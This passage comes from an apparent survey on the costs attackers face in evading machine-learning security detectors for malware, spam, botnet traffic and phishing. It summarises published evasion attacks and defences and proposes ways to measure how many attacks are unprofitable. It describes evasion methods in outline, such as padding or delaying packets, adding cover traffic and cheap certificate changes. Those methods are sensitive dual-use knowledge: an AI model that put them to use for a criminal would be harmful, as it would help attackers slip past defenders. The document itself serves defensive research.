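The network in the second row also made evasion more laborious for attackers who were free to make any change. An improved version of EvadeML needed up to 21 times as many changes to the PDF as it did against the other detectors in the study. When the researchers redesigned the attack to target this defence, it needed only up to 3.7 times as many changes, but it altered up to 10 times as many features as were altered against the other detectors, compared with 3.6 times before the redesign. The number of changes is a better guide to the attacker's labour,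 but a program makes them automatically, so even 21 times as many may require little more than computing time.

### A separate price for each feature

Many features are neither conserved nor free to change, and an attacker can alter them at a cost. Some of the same researchers built these costs into training in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019). They used ensembles, which combine the results of many decision trees. Each tree classifies a case through a series of tests, such as whether a link passes through more than three countries.

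To build a tree, the training algorithm repeatedly looks for the feature and threshold that best separate malicious examples from benign ones. The best threshold on ordinary data may be a poor choice if attackers can easily move examples across it. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with six examples. One threshold classifies all six correctly, but two are so close to it that an attacker could push them across, leaving four correct. Another threshold misclassifies one example, but an attacker can't push any across it, so the other five stay correct.

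In cost-aware training, an expert first specifies how far an attacker could plausibly raise or lower each feature. For each candidate threshold, the algorithm finds the examples an attacker could move across it. It puts each one on whichever side makes the threshold separate the two classes less well, then scores the threshold on the result. Thresholds on features that are easy to change tend to score poorly, because an attacker can move many examples across them. The trees therefore rely more on features that are hard to change.

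The researchers tested the method on 186,526 tweets with spam links and 236,146 benign tweets, using 25 features. They rated the cost of raising and lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. For instance, spammers save money by putting many domain names on the same servers. To reduce this concentration without sending less spam, they would have to rent more servers from hosts that tolerate crime, which the researchers rated as a high cost. The researchers gave the same rating to shortening the geographical distance covered by a link's redirections. The redirections of benign links mostly stay within one or two countries, but spammers often use hijacked machines around the world and can't choose where these are.

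To measure the attack cost, the researchers used an algorithm with full access to the model to find the lowest-cost change that evades it. The cost is the weighted sum of the changes to the features. In the main test the weights were 1, 2 and 4 for changes of negligible, low and medium cost, and infinite for those of high cost. The table compares several training methods under these weights. The allowance is the attacker's largest possible change to a feature, as assumed in training, given as a percentage of the feature's maximum value.

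| Training | Attack cost | Accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1× | 99.38% | 0.89% |
| Cost-aware, allowances of 8%, 4%, 2% and 0% | 9.9× | 98.24% | 2.05% |
| Cost-aware, allowances of 12%, 6%, 3% and 0% | 10.6× | 96.54% | 4.09% |
| Same 3% allowance for every feature | 8.0× | 96.59% | 5.49% |
| Same 10% allowance for every feature | 15.6× | 91.89% | 11.96% |

The paper's main result is a 10.6-fold increase in attack cost, but the version with smaller allowances achieved a 9.9-fold increase with half the false positives. In a service with a million honest users, choosing the 10.6-fold version would add 20,400 false alarms. Increasing the allowances further was counterproductive. With a maximum of 32%, the attack cost was only 3.4 times the original and the false positive rate was close to 10%.

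The last two rows come from an older training method that treats all features as equally easy to change. It can raise the attack cost more than cost-aware training did, but only by flagging far more legitimate users. The main advantage of giving features separate costs is therefore fewer false alarms for the same increase in attack cost.

All of these costs are in relative units based on expert judgement, not actual prices, so even a tenfold increase may leave a disguise profitable. Because high-cost features have infinite weights, the attacker in the test never changes them, but a real spammer might if the reward were large enough.

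### How far malicious traffic is from normal

When an attacker hides primary activity among cover, his costs depend on how rare that activity is among legitimate users. Suppose a detector accepts a query history as long as the share of suspicious queries is at most *p*. An attacker with *m* primary requests must then send *m*/*p* requests in total, at a cost of

*cm*/*p*

With ten primary requests and a cost of 0.5 per request, an attacker pays 50 if the detector allows 10% of requests to be suspicious, 500 if it allows 1%, and 5,000 if it allows 0.1%. A reward of 100 would cover only the first amount. How low the defender can set the limit depends on how often honest customers make suspicious requests.

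Experiments suggest that some bots need very little extra traffic to evade detection. Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, attacked a neural network trained on CTU-13, a Czech Technical University collection of normal network traffic and traffic from machines infected by several botnet families. They reported that an attacker could change the verdict on a case from malicious to benign by adding 12 network connections, without altering the malicious behaviour.

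Chernikova and Oprea designed FENCE to find disguises that could exist in real traffic, where many features depend on one another. They first tried a standard attack from image recognition on a second detector, which detects malicious domains. The attack succeeded 98% of the time when it could make large changes, but the results were impossible. In one, a single machine made 233.56 connections to a domain, yet the average per machine was 59.94. At each step, FENCE changes the feature with the greatest influence on the verdict, then adjusts all the features that depend on it to keep the numbers consistent.

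The 12 extra connections show how little a disguise can require, but a typical one may require more. The attacker may also have to repeat the disguise. If a detector judged each minute of traffic separately and a bot had to add 12 connections every minute, it would make 17,280 extra connections a day. This would still cost the attacker little, because the hijacked computer's owner pays for the electricity and bandwidth, but a detector that counts connections over a whole day could flag the extra traffic.

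In the main tests, the attacker knew everything about the detector. The disguises worked slightly less often when Chernikova and Oprea developed them on a substitute network instead. Detectors were easier to evade when malicious examples made up a smaller share of their training data, which is a concern in practice because real network traffic is overwhelmingly benign. Training detectors on FENCE's attacks made them harder to evade.

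Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2019), in *Hardening Random Forest Cyber Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks*, gave the attacker much less information. They used more than 20 million traffic records from CTU-13 and assumed that the attacker could neither query the detector nor learn which features it used. The attacker could only make the exchanges between a bot and its command server last slightly longer, or add a few bytes or packets. The bot still works after these changes, but they add some delay and useless data.

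An attacker who only adds things can still lower the values of some features. Flow-based detectors often use ratios such as bytes per second, which falls when a connection lasts longer but carries the same amount of data. A monotone classifier that used such ratios would therefore offer less protection than it appeared to. One solution is to remove every feature the attacker can manipulate, but Apruzzese and colleagues note that earlier studies found this reduced accuracy on ordinary traffic.

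Their own defence kept the features and changed the labels. They first trained a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on each case. If 69 of 100 trees voted "malicious", the case received a label of 0.69 instead of a yes or no. They then trained a second forest on these labels. They report that the second forest was significantly more robust to the altered traffic and at least comparable to existing detectors on ordinary traffic.

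A later study, *Deep Reinforcement Adversarial Learning against Botnet Evasion Attacks* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2020), replaced fixed alterations with a program that learns by trial and error. At each step, the program slightly increases the duration, the bytes sent, the bytes received or the number of packets, then submits the result to the detector. It stops when it evades the detector or reaches a maximum number of attempts. The researchers expected one of their two learning methods to need few queries but make larger changes, and the other to make smaller changes but need more queries. A real attacker will prefer the first if every query risks exposing him, and the second if large changes slow down his bots.

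The researchers then added the successfully disguised examples to the detectors' training data. In the best cases, the detection rate rose by nearly 25% when these examples made up 1% of the data. They report that the retrained detectors performed as well as before on ordinary traffic. Both studies tested only small changes, so an attacker willing to slow his bots considerably might do better against the retrained detectors.

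### The attacker's budget and the intensity of the attack

Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, included the cost of altering traffic in the attacker's goal. Their main target was Kitsune, a system that looks for anomalies in network traffic. The attacker has no access to Kitsune's verdicts, so he trains a substitute detector and looks for altered traffic *t*′ that minimises

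*C*(*t*′) + *λL*(*t*′, *t*)

Here *C* is the malicious score from the substitute, *L* measures how much the new traffic differs from the original traffic *t*, and *λ* is the weight the attacker gives that difference. The attacker considers only changes that keep the attack working.

This method evaded Kitsune more than 97% of the time in half of the cases that Han and colleagues tested, and less often in the other half. One likely reason is that some attacks are much more intense than others. Detectors that ignore the content of packets mostly catch attacks that depend on volume or repetition, such as floods, which overwhelm a server with traffic, and scans, which probe many machines for weaknesses.

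Suppose normal machines send about 10 packets per second, and an attacker will accept a job taking up to five times as long as usual. He can slow a scan from 30 packets per second to 10, and it will still work but take three times as long. To make a flood of 1,000 packets per second look normal, he would have to slow it by a factor of 100. Allowing more time wouldn't help, because a flood of 10 packets per second would no longer overwhelm anything. The flood's high packet rate is in effect a conserved feature, meaning that the attack needs it to work.

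The attacker could divide the flood among 100 bots that each send 10 packets per second. Each machine would then look normal, but the attacker would need 100 bots instead of one and could lose them all if a detector examined the traffic arriving at the target. The cost of hiding an intense attack therefore depends partly on the price of a bot and on where the defender monitors traffic.

Han and colleagues also proposed defending against their attack by removing the features it manipulated most. This cut the evasion rate by more than 50% in most cases. But it may have the drawback that Apruzzese and colleagues pointed out, since easily manipulated features can also help detect attackers who make no effort to hide.

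### How long the detector observes

Operators of large networks often want to classify a connection after its first few packets, because storing a longer record of every connection takes memory and delays the decision. Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026), in *NetGuise*, studied how easily someone can disguise these packets. In their setting, an internet censor runs the classifier, and the person evading it wants traffic from a blocked application to look like traffic from a particular permitted one. A botmaster would face a similar technical problem if a company classified its connections this way.

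The classifier normally examines up to 30 packets and records their size, direction and timing. The evader controls a program at each end of the connection. He can make packets larger or delay them, but he can't shrink them, send them before they are ready, or change their number, order or direction. Some disguises are therefore impossible. For example, if the blocked application opens with a large packet and the permitted one opens with a small packet, padding can't make them match.

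Wu and colleagues tested two versions of the attack. In one, the program has all 30 packets before it decides how to alter any of them. In the other, it must alter and send each packet before the next one is available. With all the packets in advance, an average of 82.0% of connections passed for the chosen application on one dataset and 81.8% on another. Without them, the averages fell to 33.2% and 5.6%. Most of the attack's success thus depended on having the packets in advance.

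A criminal's position may fall between the two. A botmaster who writes the software for both the bot and its command server can plan their exchanges in advance, so the higher figures may be a better guide to his chances. An attacker who hides inside someone else's live traffic can't plan this way. Criminals also have an easier task, because they only need to look harmless, while Wu and colleagues mostly required traffic to match one specific application. On an unfamiliar network, with all packets known in advance, their method matched the specific application 48% of the time but avoided being identified as the blocked application more than 63% of the time.

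The disguise required few resources. On the first dataset, the packet-by-packet version used 3.02% more bandwidth and took about a millisecond of computation per connection, with no queries to the classifier. Failures usually occurred because the permitted changes were insufficient or the program chose the wrong ones, not because the evader ran out of resources. Retraining the classifier helped only partly. After four rounds in which both sides adapted, the version with advance knowledge still succeeded 43.5% of the time. Repeated retraining almost eliminated evasion in the 2026 malware experiments described earlier, but that result does not necessarily carry over to network traffic.

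Wu and colleagues found that a longer observation period substantially reduced evasion. If a classifier examines 100 packets and the evader has altered only the first 30, the other 70 still look like the blocked application. The evader could alter those too. If each packet costs the same to disguise, the total cost rises about 3.3 times, but this matters little if the original cost was close to zero. Delays may be a greater burden. An average delay of 10 milliseconds per packet adds 0.3 seconds over 30 packets and one second over 100, which could disrupt an interactive application but would hardly affect a bot that reports once an hour.

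Longer observation also gives the evader more chances to make a mistake. An evader with an independent 80% chance of passing each block of 30 packets would pass three blocks 51% of the time and ten blocks only 11% of the time. The blocks are unlikely to be independent, though, because a disguise that gets past a fixed classifier once will probably do so again on similar traffic. The defender gains most when later packets contain new information, such as regular contact with the same server, which a short sample could not show.

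A defender also has to weigh the gain from waiting for more packets against the harm an attacker can do in the meantime. A bot that sends out a stolen password in its first few packets has already succeeded by the time a classifier has examined 100.

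## Measuring the share of cases that are not worth attacking

A defender has to compare cost with reward in each case to find out how many attackers have reason not to attack. Most studies report a simpler measure, such as the share of malware that evaded the detector in a test.

### Four measures

The evasion rate is the share of malicious cases that an attacker can disguise within a fixed budget. It depends heavily on the budget, and a case that the attacker disguises for almost nothing counts the same as one that uses up the whole budget.

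The minimal evasion cost, familiar from Lowd and Meek's spam filters, avoids the choice of a budget. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, define it for a phishing page *x* that a classifier *f* has detected:

MEC(*x*) = the lowest cost *C*(*x*, *x*′) for which *f*(*x*′) = legitimate

Here *x*′ is a changed version of the page and *C* adds up the costs of the changes. If no permitted changes get the page past the classifier, the page's minimal evasion cost is infinite.

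The survival curve combines these costs for a whole set of cases. At budget *B*, its height is

*S*(*B*) = share of cases with MEC(*x*) > *B*

If the researchers find every disguise that exists, the evasion rate at budget *B* is 1 − *S*(*B*), so a single evasion rate is one point on this curve.

None of these measures takes the reward into account. Suppose the detector always gives the same verdict on the same case, and a successful attack with case *x* earns *g*(*x*). The attacker profits only if MEC(*x*) is less than *g*(*x*), so the unattackable share is the share of cases where MEC(*x*) is at least *g*(*x*). If all cases earn the same amount, the survival curve at that amount gives this share, apart from cases that exactly break even. If rewards vary, the curve is not enough, because it doesn't show whether the valuable cases are the ones that are cheap to disguise. If the detector flags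 cases with some probability, no single cost guarantees that a case will pass, so the defender has to work out the attacker's best expected payoff.

### Ten jobs

In this invented example, ten criminals use a URL reputation service for jobs that need 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 13, 20, 40, 80 and 200 primary requests. Each job earns 100 and each request costs 0.5. The table compares two detectors. The fixed-limit detector accepts any account in which at most 10% of requests are primary, so an attacker must send at least ten requests in total for each primary one. The random detector, from the earlier worked example, catches an attacker with a probability equal to the primary share of his requests, and being caught costs him 300.

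| Primary requests | Minimal evasion cost, fixed limit | Profit, fixed limit | Best expected payoff, random detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 90 | 60 |
| 3 | 15 | 85 | 51 |
| 5 | 25 | 75 | 37 |
| 8 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 12 | 60 | 40 | 2 |
| 13 | 65 | 35 | −2 |
| 20 | 100 | 0 | −26 |
| 40 | 200 | −100 | −79 |
| 80 | 400 | −300 | −153 |
| 200 | 1,000 | −900 | −300 |

The minimal evasion cost in this table includes the primary requests. With a budget of 50 per job, four of the ten criminals get past the fixed limit, an evasion rate of 40%. The median minimal evasion cost is 62.5. The survival curve is at 60% for a budget of 50, 30% for 100 and 10% for 400. All ten jobs could evade the detector with an unlimited budget, but four of them would earn nothing, so 40% are unattackable.

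Against the random detector, the formula derived earlier gives a profit limit of 12.5 primary requests, so five of the ten jobs are not worth attacking. Those five jobs contain 353 of the 383 primary requests, or 92%. A defender could truthfully report either 50% of jobs or 92% of requests. The share of requests is more informative if each primary request does about the same harm, for instance by helping to keep one phishing page in use, while the share of jobs is better if each job does the same harm whatever its size.

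The share of unattackable jobs can also change while the detector stays the same. If the cost per request falls to 0.25, the profit limit rises to 25 and only 30% of the jobs are unattackable. If the loss from detection rises to 700 instead, the limit falls to 6.25 and 70% are unattackable. If the three smallest jobs were each ten times as common, there would be 37 jobs, and the same five unattackable ones would make up 14% of them.

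Changing how attackers are paid can reverse the pattern. If they earned 5 per primary request instead of a fixed reward per job, an attack would be profitable only for jobs with more than 40 primary requests. Eight of the ten jobs would then be unattackable, but they contain only 27% of the primary requests. The unattackable share therefore depends on the costs, the rewards and the population of attackers as well as the detector.

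Deterrence also changes the data a defender can use to measure it. If the criminals with the five larger jobs stay away, their attacks never enter the service's records. A defender who later measured the unattackable share from recorded attacks would find that all were worth making, and might conclude that her detector deters nobody.

### Impossible and unprofitable cases

Evasion is infeasible if no combination of changes available to the attacker gets the case past the detector, however much he spends. It is unprofitable if such a combination exists but costs at least as much as it earns. A rational attacker attempts neither. Lower prices or a richer victim can make an unprofitable attack worthwhile, but an infeasible one becomes possible only if the attacker discovers a kind of change that he could not make before.

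In the Twitter results of Kireev and colleagues, given earlier, the attack found no disguise at any price for 13% of cases. For another 65%, it found only disguises that cost more than they earned, while the remaining 22% at least broke even. Most of the protection therefore comes from cost, which the researchers estimated only roughly. They priced changes to an account's features at between 2.5 cents, for likes and retweets, and $2, for tweets and replies. They measured the gain from an account by its number of followers, in effect valuing each follower at a dollar. At a lower value per follower, fewer than 22% of the accounts would be worth disguising.

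The cost of evasion hardly matters on the home-loan data. Kireev and colleagues assumed that an applicant could change 28 of the 33 features, at costs ranging from 10 cents for changing the hour of the application to $1,000 for forging evidence such as a university diploma, and $10,000 for each round of improving a credit score. They counted the whole loan as the gain, as if the applicant never meant to repay any of it. The average successful disguise left a profit of between $400,000 and $600,000, depending on the classifier. With margins this large, an attacker will use almost any disguise he can find, so the lender is protected only when no disguise is feasible.

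Removing every feature that the attacker can change, the defence mentioned earlier, makes evasion infeasible, but Kireev and colleagues found that the resulting loss of accuracy varied widely. On the Twitter data, accuracy fell only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so the features the attacker could change had contributed almost nothing. It fell from 75.5% to 68.5% on the financial transactions and from 68.0% to 55.6% on the loans, the latter not much better than guessing. The defence also works only while the list of changeable features is complete.

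Averages over several classifiers can hide large differences. On the transaction data, the attack got nearly all test cases past a neural network, at an average profit of $125. Its success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower. But the logistic regression was only 62% accurate, so a bank would benefit little from its resistance to the attack.

### Phishing pages and their cheapest disguises

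Allagan and colleagues calculated minimal evasion costs for a standard collection of 11,055 websites, of which 4,898 are phishing sites. Thirty features describe each site. A feature is −1 if it looks like phishing, 0 if it is neutral and +1 if it looks legitimate. The researchers trained four common types of classifier on three quarters of the sites: logistic regression, a random forest and two versions of boosted trees, which are ensembles whose trees correct one another's mistakes. The classifiers were 92.7% to 96.5% accurate on the remaining sites.

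The simulated attacker can only raise features towards +1, which removes signs of phishing. The cost of a change depends on how long it takes, with one unit for a change he can make within a day and four for one that takes weeks. The researchers chose this scale because earlier work found that half of phishing campaigns last less than 21 hours and 95% end within 72 hours.

| Type of feature | Examples | One step up | From −1 to +1 |
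|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Security certificate, destination of links | 1 | 2 |
| Semi-domain | Length of domain registration, presence in Google's index | 3 | 6 |
| Infrastructure | Age of domain, visitor traffic | 4 | 8 |

These are the base costs. Under a stricter schedule, infrastructure features can't reach +1, because a short campaign has no time to build a real history.

Allagan and colleagues looked for the lowest-cost disguise with uniform-cost search, which examines changed versions of a page in order of cost, so the first version the classifier accepts has the lowest cost. They ran the search on 300 phishing pages that all four classifiers had detected, up to a total cost of 18. The table gives the range across classifiers for three sets of features.

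| Features | Costs | Accuracy | Median minimal evasion cost | No evasion within 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Base or strict | 92.7–96.5% | 2 | 0% |
| 8, mostly infrastructure | Base | 86.9–90.4% | 2 | 0% |
| 8, mostly infrastructure | Strict | 86.9–90.4% | 2 | 0–19% |
| 7, surface only | Base | 86.2–87.1% | 1 | 0% |

A budget of 2 is enough to move one surface feature from its worst value to its best. With all 30 features, almost no pages survived a budget of 4, so a few days' work would disguise nearly every page. With surface features only, fewer than 5% of pages survived a budget of 2. When the four classifiers used all 30 features, three features accounted for 78% to 98% of the changes in the disguises that needed the smallest budget. With boosted trees, these were the destination of the page's links, its certificate, and the address its forms send data to.

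In the eight-feature set, one low-cost feature undid much of the protection from the others. Most of the eight take weeks to change, but anyone can obtain a certificate for free, and nearly all the lowest-cost disguises began with that feature. Under the strict costs, 17% to 19% of pages had no evasion within the budget when the classifier was an ensemble of trees, and the survival curve levelled off near 18%. The median evasion cost for the other pages remained 2, so the stricter costs ruled out evasion for some pages without raising its cost for the typical page.

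The pages without an evasion already had the best value for the certificate, so phishers could not make that cheap improvement. The result therefore also depends on how many phishers in the population have certificates. If more obtained them, a larger share of detected pages might count as impossible to disguise, although a detector retrained on such pages would probably give the certificate less weight.

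Allagan and colleagues explain the low medians with a proposition about the cheapest single change. Suppose this change costs *c*_min and a share *α* of the detected pages can get past the classifier with one such change. Then at least a share *α* of the pages has a minimal evasion cost of at most *c*_min, and if *α* is at least half, the median can't exceed *c*_min. They conclude that this limit applies to every classifier unless the defender changes the features or the costs.

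The proposition is true by definition, but it does not fully support this conclusion. The measured *α* was 62% for the surface features, which does fix the median at 1. For the full set it was 31%, so the median of 2 is an experimental finding and not a consequence of the proposition. The share *α* also depends on the classifier. A classifier that ignored the certificate would give the attacker no reason to obtain one, though it would probably be less accurate. In the only tests where some pages had no evasion, 17% to 19% of pages could not be disguised from the tree ensembles, while every page could be disguised from logistic regression.

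These percentages come from 51 to 57 pages out of 300, and the sampling error of about four percentage points either way is too large to rank the tree ensembles against each other. "No evasion" means that none exists at a cost of 18 or less, so some of these pages may have one at a higher cost. A real phisher could also do more than remove warning signs, for example by adding harmless-looking content. Allagan and colleagues expect that this would leave fewer pages without an evasion, perhaps none. The collection dates from 2015 and lacks many of the signals that current detectors use.

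The study also condenses each survival curve into an index, the average height of the curve between 0 and 18. The published values look too low. Every change costs at least 1, so the curve stays at its full height of 1 for any smaller budget, and the index can't be less than 1/18, or about 0.056. But the values for the surface features are 0.042 to 0.049. The curves and medians are safer to rely on.

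The study measures costs in time and assigns no reward to a successful page, so its results can't show how many pages are unprofitable to disguise. A phisher whose page stays up for a day might consider any cost above 1 too high, while one who expects to steal from a company's accounts might find weeks of preparation worthwhile.

### When a search finds no disguise

A search for a disguise may find one, prove that none exists among the permitted changes, or stop without an answer. Only proof shows that evasion is infeasible, but researchers often count an inconclusive search as proof.

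Greedy search, the most common method, makes whichever single change looks best at each step. It is fast, but it can miss changes that work only in combination, and it can end with an expensive disguise when a cheap one exists. The greedy search of Kireev and colleagues sometimes missed much cheaper disguises. The ones it found cost an average of 1.8 times the minimum, though only 1.03 times against their neural network. If the cheapest disguise costs 60 and the attack earns 100, a search that finds only a disguise at 1.8 times the minimum will put the cost at 108 and wrongly class the attack as unprofitable.

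The transaction results show how much the search can affect the evasion rate. At the listed prices, changing all three features open to the attacker costs $20.30, so a budget of $30 already buys every possible disguise. Yet when Kireev and colleagues removed the budget limit, the greedy method's success rate rose from 57% to 68%, while another search method's fell from 56% to 53%. Extra money can't explain either change. Some of the searches must have missed available disguises, or the test runs differed in some other way.

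An attacker who must test disguises on a live service may also run out of attempts. Allagan and colleagues gave a greedy attacker 50, 100 or 500 queries and compared the results with exact search. With all 30 features and the base costs, the largest gap between the two at a budget of 2 was 8 percentage points, and it narrowed quickly as the number of queries grew. Greedy search does well in this setting because the typical page needs only one or two changes, and there are at most 60 single changes to try. It is likely to fall further behind exact search when a disguise takes many changes that depend on one another.

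The minimal evasion cost excludes what the attacker spends finding the disguise. If each query costs 0.5, 50 queries add 25 to his costs, and a service that notices the attempts may close his account before he learns anything. Exact search gives the defender a cautious estimate because it assumes the attacker uses the best disguise on the researchers' list, whether or not he could have found it.

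### Exact search and its limits

Exact search becomes slow as detectors grow. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) showed how to find the minimal evasion cost for an ensemble of decision trees by expressing the trees' structure as linear equations and inequalities, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1, and giving these to a standard optimisation program. Chen and colleagues point out in their work on cost-aware trees that if the constraints have no solution, no disguise exists within the permitted changes.

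Kantchelian and colleagues also proved that even deciding whether any input gets a given verdict from a tree ensemble is NP-complete, so no known method solves every such problem quickly. Programs for the task therefore have a time limit, as *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) explains, and cases that reach it remain unresolved.

In an experiment on images of handwritten digits instead of malware, researchers trained an ensemble of 1,000 trees on more than 11 million disguised examples to make it harder to evade. The exact search for the minimal evasion cost was still running after a day, so they used the best disguise found in an hour, which gives only an upper bound on that cost. Hardening a detector can thus make evasion costs harder to measure as well as make the detector harder to evade, and researchers who rely on timed searches may confuse the two effects.

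How robust the same model appears depends on how the attacker's changes are measured. Kantchelian and colleagues trained it against attackers who change as few pixels as possible, and it was the most robust of the eight models they compared by that measure. By three other measures, based on how far the pixel values move, it was easier to evade than the ordinary ensemble.

A defender doesn't need to search for a type of attack that the detector's design rules out. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents such a detector for Android apps, called MalSets. It turns each feature of an app, such as a permission, into a list of numbers and keeps only the highest number in each position across all features. Adding a feature can raise these maximums but never lower them. The final score is a weighted sum of the maximums with no negative weights, so additions can't lower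 the score either. MalSets is therefore a monotone classifier, and on malware that it already detects, its survival curve for additions stays at 100% for every budget.

Herzog and colleagues also attacked the detector with five methods, each of which could insert up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps, and none evaded it. The proof is stronger evidence than these tests because it covers any number of additions from any source. It does not cover attackers who remove or obscure code. The researchers acknowledge that this is feasible but did not study it, and evading the detector this way might take little effort.

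For most detectors there is no such proof, and measured success rates vary widely between attacks. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested a detector that converts Windows programs into images and adapts to new malware each month. An attack that altered the image directly evaded it every time. MalGuise, which rewrites the program while keeping it working, succeeded 13% of the time. MalGuise evaded an older detector more than 90% of the time, so its low success here isn't simply due to a weak attack.

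The 100% figure may overstate the danger, because an altered image need not correspond to a working program. The 13% figure may understate it, because MalGuise could make at most six modifications and tried only 40 options for each. The true share of programs that an attacker could disguise may lie anywhere from 13% to 100%. Similarly, the near-zero evasion rates in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* show that the searches almost always failed, but evasion may still have been possible in those cases.

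### Which cases to count

Most studies measure evasion only among the malicious cases that the detector caught before any disguise. This separates the effect of the disguise from ordinary detection errors, but it can make a poor detector look better than it is. Suppose detector A catches 95 of 100 malicious programs, and disguises then get 40 of those past it. Detector B catches only the 50 most obvious programs, and disguises get 10 of those past it. The evasion rate is 42% for A and 20% for B, but A still catches 55 of the 100 programs after the disguises, while B catches only 40.

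A survival curve should count all malicious cases, including those the detector misses before any attack. These have a minimal evasion cost of zero, so the curve starts at the ordinary detection rate instead of at 100%. In the phishing study, logistic regression missed 10% of phishing pages before any attack and the best boosted trees missed 4.7%, but the study's survival curves exclude those pages.

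Comparing several detectors is also difficult because each one catches a different set of cases. Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine of their detectors had caught, so that every evasion rate had the same denominator. This makes the comparison fair but can leave very few cases. Of the 1,337 malware samples in their collection for September 2024, all nine detectors caught 317 at a false positive rate of 2% and just 54 at 0.5%. One detector caught far less malware than the others, which reduced the number of samples available for testing all nine.

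The samples that remain are the ones every detector recognised most easily, and they may also be the hardest to disguise. Evasion rates on a common set are therefore useful for ranking detectors but probably underestimate the danger. Allagan and colleagues checked for this by repeating their measurements on all the pages each classifier had caught, and the medians did not change. However, all four of their classifiers caught at least 90% of the pages, and the result would be less likely to hold where detectors disagree more.

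### Reporting uncertain results

A defender who is unsure of the costs can still find out which conclusions depend on them. In the ten-job example, suppose a request costs either 0.25 or 0.5 and the loss from detection is either 300 or 700. Depending on the combination, between 30% and 70% of the jobs are not worth attacking. The jobs with 40, 80 and 200 primary requests are not worth attacking under any combination, while the jobs with 2, 3 and 5 are worth attacking under all of them. Better cost estimates would matter only for the other four jobs.

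Allagan and colleagues similarly varied their cost schedule. Multiplying the cost of surface features by two, three or four raised the median minimal evasion cost from 2 to 4, 6 or 8. Halving or doubling the costs of the slower changes did not affect the median, because phishers rarely needed those changes. Treating the certificate as a semi-domain feature raised the median to 3 for the set of eight features but left it at 2 for the full set, which offered other low-cost changes. A defender could conclude that she would learn little from researching the cost of domain history and should instead find out how easily phishers can change their links and forms.

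A study can also report each possible outcome separately instead of combining them into one rate. The table gives invented results for 1,000 malicious cases. Each disguise it lists is the cheapest for that case, as found by an exact search.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Detector misses the case without any disguise | 100 |
| Cheapest disguise makes a profit | 500 |
| Cheapest disguise only breaks even or makes a loss | 150 |
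| Search proves that no disguise exists | 90 |
| Search runs out of time | 160 |

At least 240 cases are unattackable, and the number rises to 400 if no profitable disguise exists for any of the 160 cases whose searches did not finish. That is 24% to 40% of all cases, or 27% to 44% of those that the detector caught at first. A study that ignored profit and counted every failed search as a success for the detector would report that 28% of detected cases withstood attack. This figure is close to the 27% lower bound only by coincidence, because it leaves out the 150 unprofitable cases and includes the unresolved ones.

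Alongside these shares, a study should report the false positive rate and how far each case is from breaking even. Among the ten jobs, the one with 13 primary requests would lose 2 and the one with 200 would lose 300, but both count equally towards the 50%. A small fall in prices would make the first job profitable but not the second. If researchers publish the minimal evasion cost and reward for each case, along with the changes they allowed, a defender who faces other prices can recalculate the share.

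## How far real attackers match the cost model

A defender who wants to work out which attacks are unprofitable needs real prices for the attacker's resources and has to assume that the attacker acts on them. Few of those prices are public, and some attackers are not trying to make money. The cost model fits best when a criminal runs the same kind of attack many times and needs to make a profit from it.

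### What a request costs

The price of a domain name is easy to find. In *An Evasion Attack against ML-based Phishing URL Detectors*, Sabir, Babar and Gaire (2020) wrote a program to generate web addresses resembling those of known brands and tested the addresses on 41 learned detectors that judge a page by its address alone. A new address took 23 milliseconds to generate and cost a median of $11.99 a year to register. On average, the attack succeeded 66% of the time for famous brands and 85% for less popular ones.

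An attacker who registers such addresses without testing them would pay about $18 for each one that passes as a famous brand, and about $14 for each of the others. When Sabir and colleagues retrained the detectors on similar addresses, the success rate fell by only 6% on average. Even if the 6% means percentage points, the price of a passing address would rise only from $18 to $20. These are 2020 prices, and a later check of the page's content might still catch the attacker.

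One domain can serve many visitors, so to find the cost per request, a defender has to divide the price of a resource by the number of requests the attacker gets from it. If an account costs $2 and the service lets it send 10,000 queries, each query costs 0.02 cents. With a quota of 20 queries, each one costs 10 cents. The service's own rules can therefore affect the cost per request more than criminal market prices do.

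The owners of stolen machines pay the running costs, but an attacker's requests still cost him whatever he could have earned by using the machines for something else. Suppose a bot rents for $1 a day and can send 100,000 requests in that time. If its botmaster uses half of this capacity himself, he gives up 50 cents of rent, or 0.001 cents per request. If he has more bots than customers, he loses no rent by using the idle ones. Cover activity is then almost free, and only quotas or the losses from being caught can deter him.

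### What an attacker loses when caught

The cost per detection depends on how quickly the attacker can replace what he lost. If a replacement costs *b*, takes *t* days to set up, and would have earned *v* a day, he loses about

*b* + *vt*

Suppose a phishing page earns $50 a day and a new domain costs $12. An attacker who gets the page back online in two hours loses about $16, including the price of the domain, while one who takes a week loses $362. Delaying an attacker can therefore matter far more than raising the price of a domain.

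Hutchings, Pastrana and Clayton, in *Displacing big data*, describe how phishing sites tend to reappear soon after a takedown. An attacker who put the page on a hijacked website can put it back there if nobody has fixed the weakness that let him in. Otherwise he can move to a new domain or to a hosting company that tolerates abuse. A defender can estimate *t* from her own takedown records, although she will miss replacements that she doesn't recognise as the same attacker's work.

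A payment account may be harder to replace than a web page because all of a criminal's customers depend on it. Hutchings and colleagues give the example of booter services, which flood websites with traffic for a fee. When payment companies blocked their accounts, the operators began to accept bitcoin. The block cost them something only until they arranged another way to collect money.

### Attacks that never happen

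Herley argued in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012) that many attacks pose no economic threat because they cannot make a profit. Few malicious programs produce cash directly. Someone has to answer the victim's emails, or recruit people to move money out of a bank account, and repeat that work for each victim.

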